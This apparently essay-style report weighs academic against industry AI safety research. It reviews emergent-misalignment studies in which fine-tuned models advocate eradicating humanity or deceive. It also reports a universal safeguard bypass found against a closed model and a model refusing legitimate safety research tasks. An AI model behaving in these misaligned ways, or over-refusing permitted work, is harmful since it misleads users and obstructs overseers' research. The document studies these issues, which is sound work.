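The largest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. It found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, so a benchmark can measure something other than capabilities and still not measure what its name suggests. It also found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for new models, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This supports Ren and colleagues' warning about the version of BBQ that gives enough context to answer the questions.

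### An example: emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, bad data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated eradicating humanity. A control trained on secure code did not behave this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

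OpenAI researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, which made it possible to study on a small budget. A model organism is a simple system for studying a problem, like the fruit fly in genetics. Their datasets include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on these three topics gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time,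 respectively.

The training takes little compute. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used one data-centre GPU for each run. At the speed assumed in the earlier fine-tuning example, training on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 23 minutes.

Most studies use an AI judge to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. This metric is usable but fragile. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules at the cut-off, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

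The training data can also produce misleading results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice, then retrained it on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

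These weaknesses left room for a project to build a better metric. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) made a 3,202-item benchmark that tests eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed substantially on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception.

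When models are fine-tuned on insecure code, results from small models poorly predict results from large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Only two open-weight models became misaligned in both of their runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, but the largest models account for most of it. A line fitted to the small models would have predicted almost no misalignment at any size.

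Training on bad advice affects small models more readily. Reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, and the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Some of this effect may come from overlap in topic, since their test prompts also deal with harm and safety. On TruthfulQA, which is further from medicine, only seven of the 12 models got worse.

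Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the increase in misbehaviour among eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured this increase as a share of the largest possible, averaged over 13 datasets. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.217 at 4 billion parameters and 0.220 at 12 billion, while Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.236 at 8 billion and 0.197 at 32 billion. An earlier study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein found a steep rise across the same two Qwen3 models on medical data, from at most 9% to about 42%. The studies may disagree because they used different data and questions, but together they give no reliable trend to extrapolate.

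Evidence about the mechanism is also mixed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features in GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening a "toxic persona" feature made the model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in misaligned versions. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models, and strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. This is one of the better examples of an interpretability finding that holds across very different models. But Rao and colleagues could not consistently link misbehaviour to the abrupt change that Turner and colleagues had reported in the adapter's weights during training.

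Many open-weight models show the effect, but a group should try several. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in Domingues and colleagues' experiments. It may be unusually robust, or the fine-tuning may have missed much of the model, because the adapters altered the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. A group that tested only this model could have mistaken a limitation of its fine-tuning method for a safety property of the model.

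**General capabilities.** Fine-tuning can make a model less competent, and the main danger is mistaking this damage for misalignment. Ministral-3-14B had the largest rise in misbehaviour in Domingues and colleagues' study, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests. Even harmless data can have an effect. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, the judge classified 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned. Researchers need a harmless control and a capability test before they can attribute a rate of misbehaviour to bad data.

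A proposed remedy needs a capability test too, since a method could reduce misalignment by preventing the model from learning. Schreiber and Goldstein tried stopping the fine-tuning early. In five of the seven runs that had produced misalignment, stopping early avoided the misalignment while the model kept at least 90% of the skill it was learning.

### What this shows about frontier models

Emergent misalignment happened in GPT-4o, so we don't need to extrapolate from small models to know that it can happen in a large one. It is less clear whether it happens in the frontier models of late 2026. The two newest models in Domingues and colleagues' study, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Outsiders are also limited in what they can check. GPT-4o was the only closed model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, because Anthropic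 and Google did not offer a way to fine-tune theirs.

Misalignment rates transfer least well, since they change with the judge, the questions, the data and the model family. An explanation such as the persona features is more useful, because a company can check for it in its own models. A university group can reasonably offer such an explanation, or a remedy such as early stopping, for a company to test at full scale. The group should report misalignment rates only for the models it trained.

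## What academics do better and worse than companies

If a company has to run the full-scale test anyway, a safety researcher could work for one. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), David Krueger explained choosing academia instead, after getting a tenure-track job at Cambridge. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Krueger accepted the usual case for industry, that companies offer more resources and fewer duties besides research, and that someone inside the company that builds advanced AI may influence how it is built.

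Krueger gave more weight to training other people, and roughly estimated that a professor could produce about 10 new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three. If all of them trained others at the same rate, the professor's trainees would add 100 researchers over the next five years, and the industry researcher's would add nine. Krueger's two numbers are guesses, and the real gap is surely smaller because most PhD students never become professors.

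Krueger also wanted to speak freely. The post says radical regulation is probably necessary and technology companies are unlikely to support rules that threaten their core business. A professor at a leading university can campaign for such rules, has more status than a company scientist, and is hard to fire once tenured.

All of this takes time, so the case for academia depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. Krueger thought academia was clearly better if that was more than five to ten years away, and agreed that the figure was more like 10 to 15 for someone just starting a PhD. Some forecasts are now much shorter. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems design experiments and put the result into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, but if the new date is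 even roughly right, a student who starts a PhD now will finish too late. Krueger argued in 2021 that our chances are poor if AI comes that soon, so it may make sense to plan for having more time, though this isn't evidence that we will have it.

One commenter doubted the training argument too, saying that students can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes and that good research draws people into a field by giving them problems to work on. Early research may also matter more than later research, which favours whichever workplace produces research faster. Krueger agreed that someone with a clear research agenda, and good reason to think nobody else would pursue it, should put the research first.

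### Whether useful work needs large models

Another commenter asked what happens in areas where good research takes a lot of compute. Many people in language research thought that industry had done almost all the important recent work. Safety ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, were hard to test without a good language model. A professor might then achieve little through research and contribute only by training students who left for companies.

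Krueger replied that academics could work with companies or lobby for government money. Krueger also said that toy problems were more useful than most people thought, even for debate, and that scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance changes with its size and training data, could help.

Much of the objection no longer holds, because universities can now test debate on capable open-weight language models. Scaling laws help less than Krueger hoped when behaviour doesn't change smoothly with model size, as with the models fine-tuned on insecure code. Partnering with a company solves the access problem but gives the company some say over the work, which Krueger chose academia partly to avoid.

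### What academic careers reward

The 2022 forum post *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing papers is good for safety research because it forces researchers to give concrete answers to concrete problems. One commenter thought the need to publish was harmful because it leads academics to study current systems and pick subproblems that don't take long, while neglecting the core difficulties. The author conceded that some of this would happen, but thought that a field optimizing for a slightly wrong measure was still better off than one that could not measure its progress at all.

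Another participant worried that simplified problems would mislead people into thinking the real problem was easier. On this view, simplifying the problem without losing what makes it hard may be the hardest part of the work.

A third commenter suggested that the existing safety community state the problems and academics solve them. Steven, another commenter, doubted that academics were better even at solving problems already defined for them. He said mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, had been well defined for at least two years, yet researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The reply was that academics had produced SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions. Steven and the post's author eventually agreed that people should choose between universities,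 companies and nonprofits case by case.

The complaint about incentives applies to the advice drawn from *Pragmatic AI Safety*. A problem with a ready metric and experiments that need little compute also yields a quick paper, so a student who follows the advice sincerely will often choose the same project as one who only wants publications. The four tests in the previous section don't distinguish the two students either, because none of the tests is about whether solving the problem would prevent serious harm.

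### Speed and the freedom to publish

Companies have more engineers and better tools, and they move faster. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account that its median researcher, using models months ahead of the public ones, gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. Companies also pay more. The average stipend for a computer science PhD student is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

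Academic publishing adds further delay. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which the head of Apollo Research, a safety nonprofit, likened to three years in other fields. Many safety researchers outside universities skip the conferences. When Krueger asked some of them why in 2023, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Academics who study language models complain that, as a result, newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering old methods.

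Companies restrict what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI began doing so around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Claims about how good AI would be also faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This is one anonymous account of one company, but readers of company research could not detect the bias it describes, because they cannot see which papers are missing.

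Universities are not fully independent either. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so universities get much of their money for it from donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early. Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders and also Transformer's main backer, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, including universities. A professor who depends on a few like-minded donors for grants and GPUs has some reason to share their priorities.

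A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 bears on how freely company researchers can talk to outsiders. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers' letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

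OpenAI did not explain further, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. But on both accounts, the company decides what its safety staff may share and can fire them for sharing more. A tenured professor has much more protection but usually much less inside knowledge.

In the same month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio has a stake in the question because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer models away from commercial pressure and had raised $30 million by June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Leaving also has a drawback, which Krueger acknowledged in 2021. If a company builds the decisive system, people inside it will have more influence than people at universities.

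### What outsiders can do with closed models

An outside researcher can pay to send prompts to a closed model, give it tools and record what it does. The NAIRR pilot can cover some of the cost. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) shows how much one academic can do this way. Kanke, at the University of Minnesota, had six frontier models read recent papers on language processing and propose follow-up experiments. A set of five proposals cost between $7 and $46 on average, depending on the model and on whether it worked alone or as a team. Other AI agents then ran the experiments, most on a single A100 for at most 45 minutes each. Even if all 415 had used their full time, they would have taken about 13 GPU-days.

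Outsiders can't read a closed model's weights or internal activations, which rules out most interpretability research on it. They can fine-tune the model only if the company offers that service, and they rarely know what it was trained on. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks, and its provider refused Kanke's requests on one of seven papers. Safety researchers often have to use harmful prompts, so they may get more refusals than other researchers.

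Even governments can't always check what a company releases. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version, as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A university group that publishes a weakness in a closed model would probably have the same trouble checking the fix.

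A job at a company doesn't guarantee full access to the best models. Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on those models. Some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Academics now also have to compete with AI agents, and the clearest evidence comes from small open-weight models, the kind a university can afford to train. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obeying harmful requests in disguise. The models to be fixed had 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

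1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method.
2. A monitor checks the code and rejects methods that copy a stronger model's answers or use test data.
3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a newer version of the H100.
4. A separate evaluator scores the result on three to five safety benchmarks and checks general capabilities.
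5. The agent shares the result with the others and tries again.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero. This stops agents from fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

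The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on an unseen benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while the human ideas closed 20%.

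The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The capability check was also loose. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the test was too small to distinguish such drops from chance. A university group could rerun the winners on a larger test to find out how much capability was lost in achieving the safety gains.

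Still, the agents are cheap, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150 an hour paid to the researchers. Running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes about three GPU-days, plus the time for evaluation. Anthropic spent more on an earlier project, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. That project cost $22 per agent-hour, including training. At that rate, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $5,300.

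Jaffe and Sherburn tested a different skill, the efficient use of experiments. An AI model or a human expert chose the experiments, and a separate agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. A model got a compute multiplier of 2 if it took 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40. Over the seven tasks that it did not refuse, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months.

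Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers. Models look weaker at deciding which projects deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

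Kanke's results support the same conclusion. Three AI auditors rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The models ranked their own proposals before any experiment ran. Their top-ranked proposals matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first proposal each model wrote.

Baig and colleagues' study does not show that human judgement is reliable. The researchers who took part agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals with each other. The 77% comes from pairs selected because the researchers felt confident and gave them clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark measures what researchers prefer, not which projects would have worked.

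### How agents change the choice of problem

One benefit of agents for a group with four GPUs is that they can help it get more from its hardware. Anthropic has released the software from its study, so a university can run the same search for the price of the agents and a few GPU-days. A group that gets 2.3 times as much from each GPU-hour can take on projects that would otherwise need more compute than it has.

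Companies have the same agents, though, along with stronger unreleased ones and far more GPUs. In the same report, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. No university could have run that experiment, because it required access to the early version.

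Agents therefore help small groups do more, but they also weaken the case for those groups to work on well-measured problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that had several public benchmarks, appeared in small open-weight models, and left clear room for improvement. They also required methods to pass a capability check. These conditions are close to the four tests in the previous section. The same features make a problem suitable for a small academic budget and for an agent that costs $4 an hour, and a method that agents would find in two days is a poor subject for a PhD.

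Defining the problem looks like a better use of an academic's time, and it takes little compute. Agents that improve a score can't start on a failure that is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found that results from training against one benchmark did not generalise, so each failure needs several benchmarks that measure it in different ways. Someone also has to check the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers by hand.

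Checking the agents' conclusions is also likely to become more important. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce badly misleading safety cases (the arguments and evidence that a system is safe to use), even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greatest where no benchmark can check the work and people have to judge it themselves. Academics whose jobs don't depend on the company are well placed to judge such work if the company lets them see the evidence.

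This advantage may not last. Models have improved quickly at choosing experiments, and they could improve at judging proposals within the five or six years of a PhD. A group considering a well-measured problem can at least run the agents on it for two days to see how much progress they make. If they close most of the gap, the group can study what the winning method breaks, or build a benchmark on which it fails. If they make little progress, the problem may still be worth a student's time.
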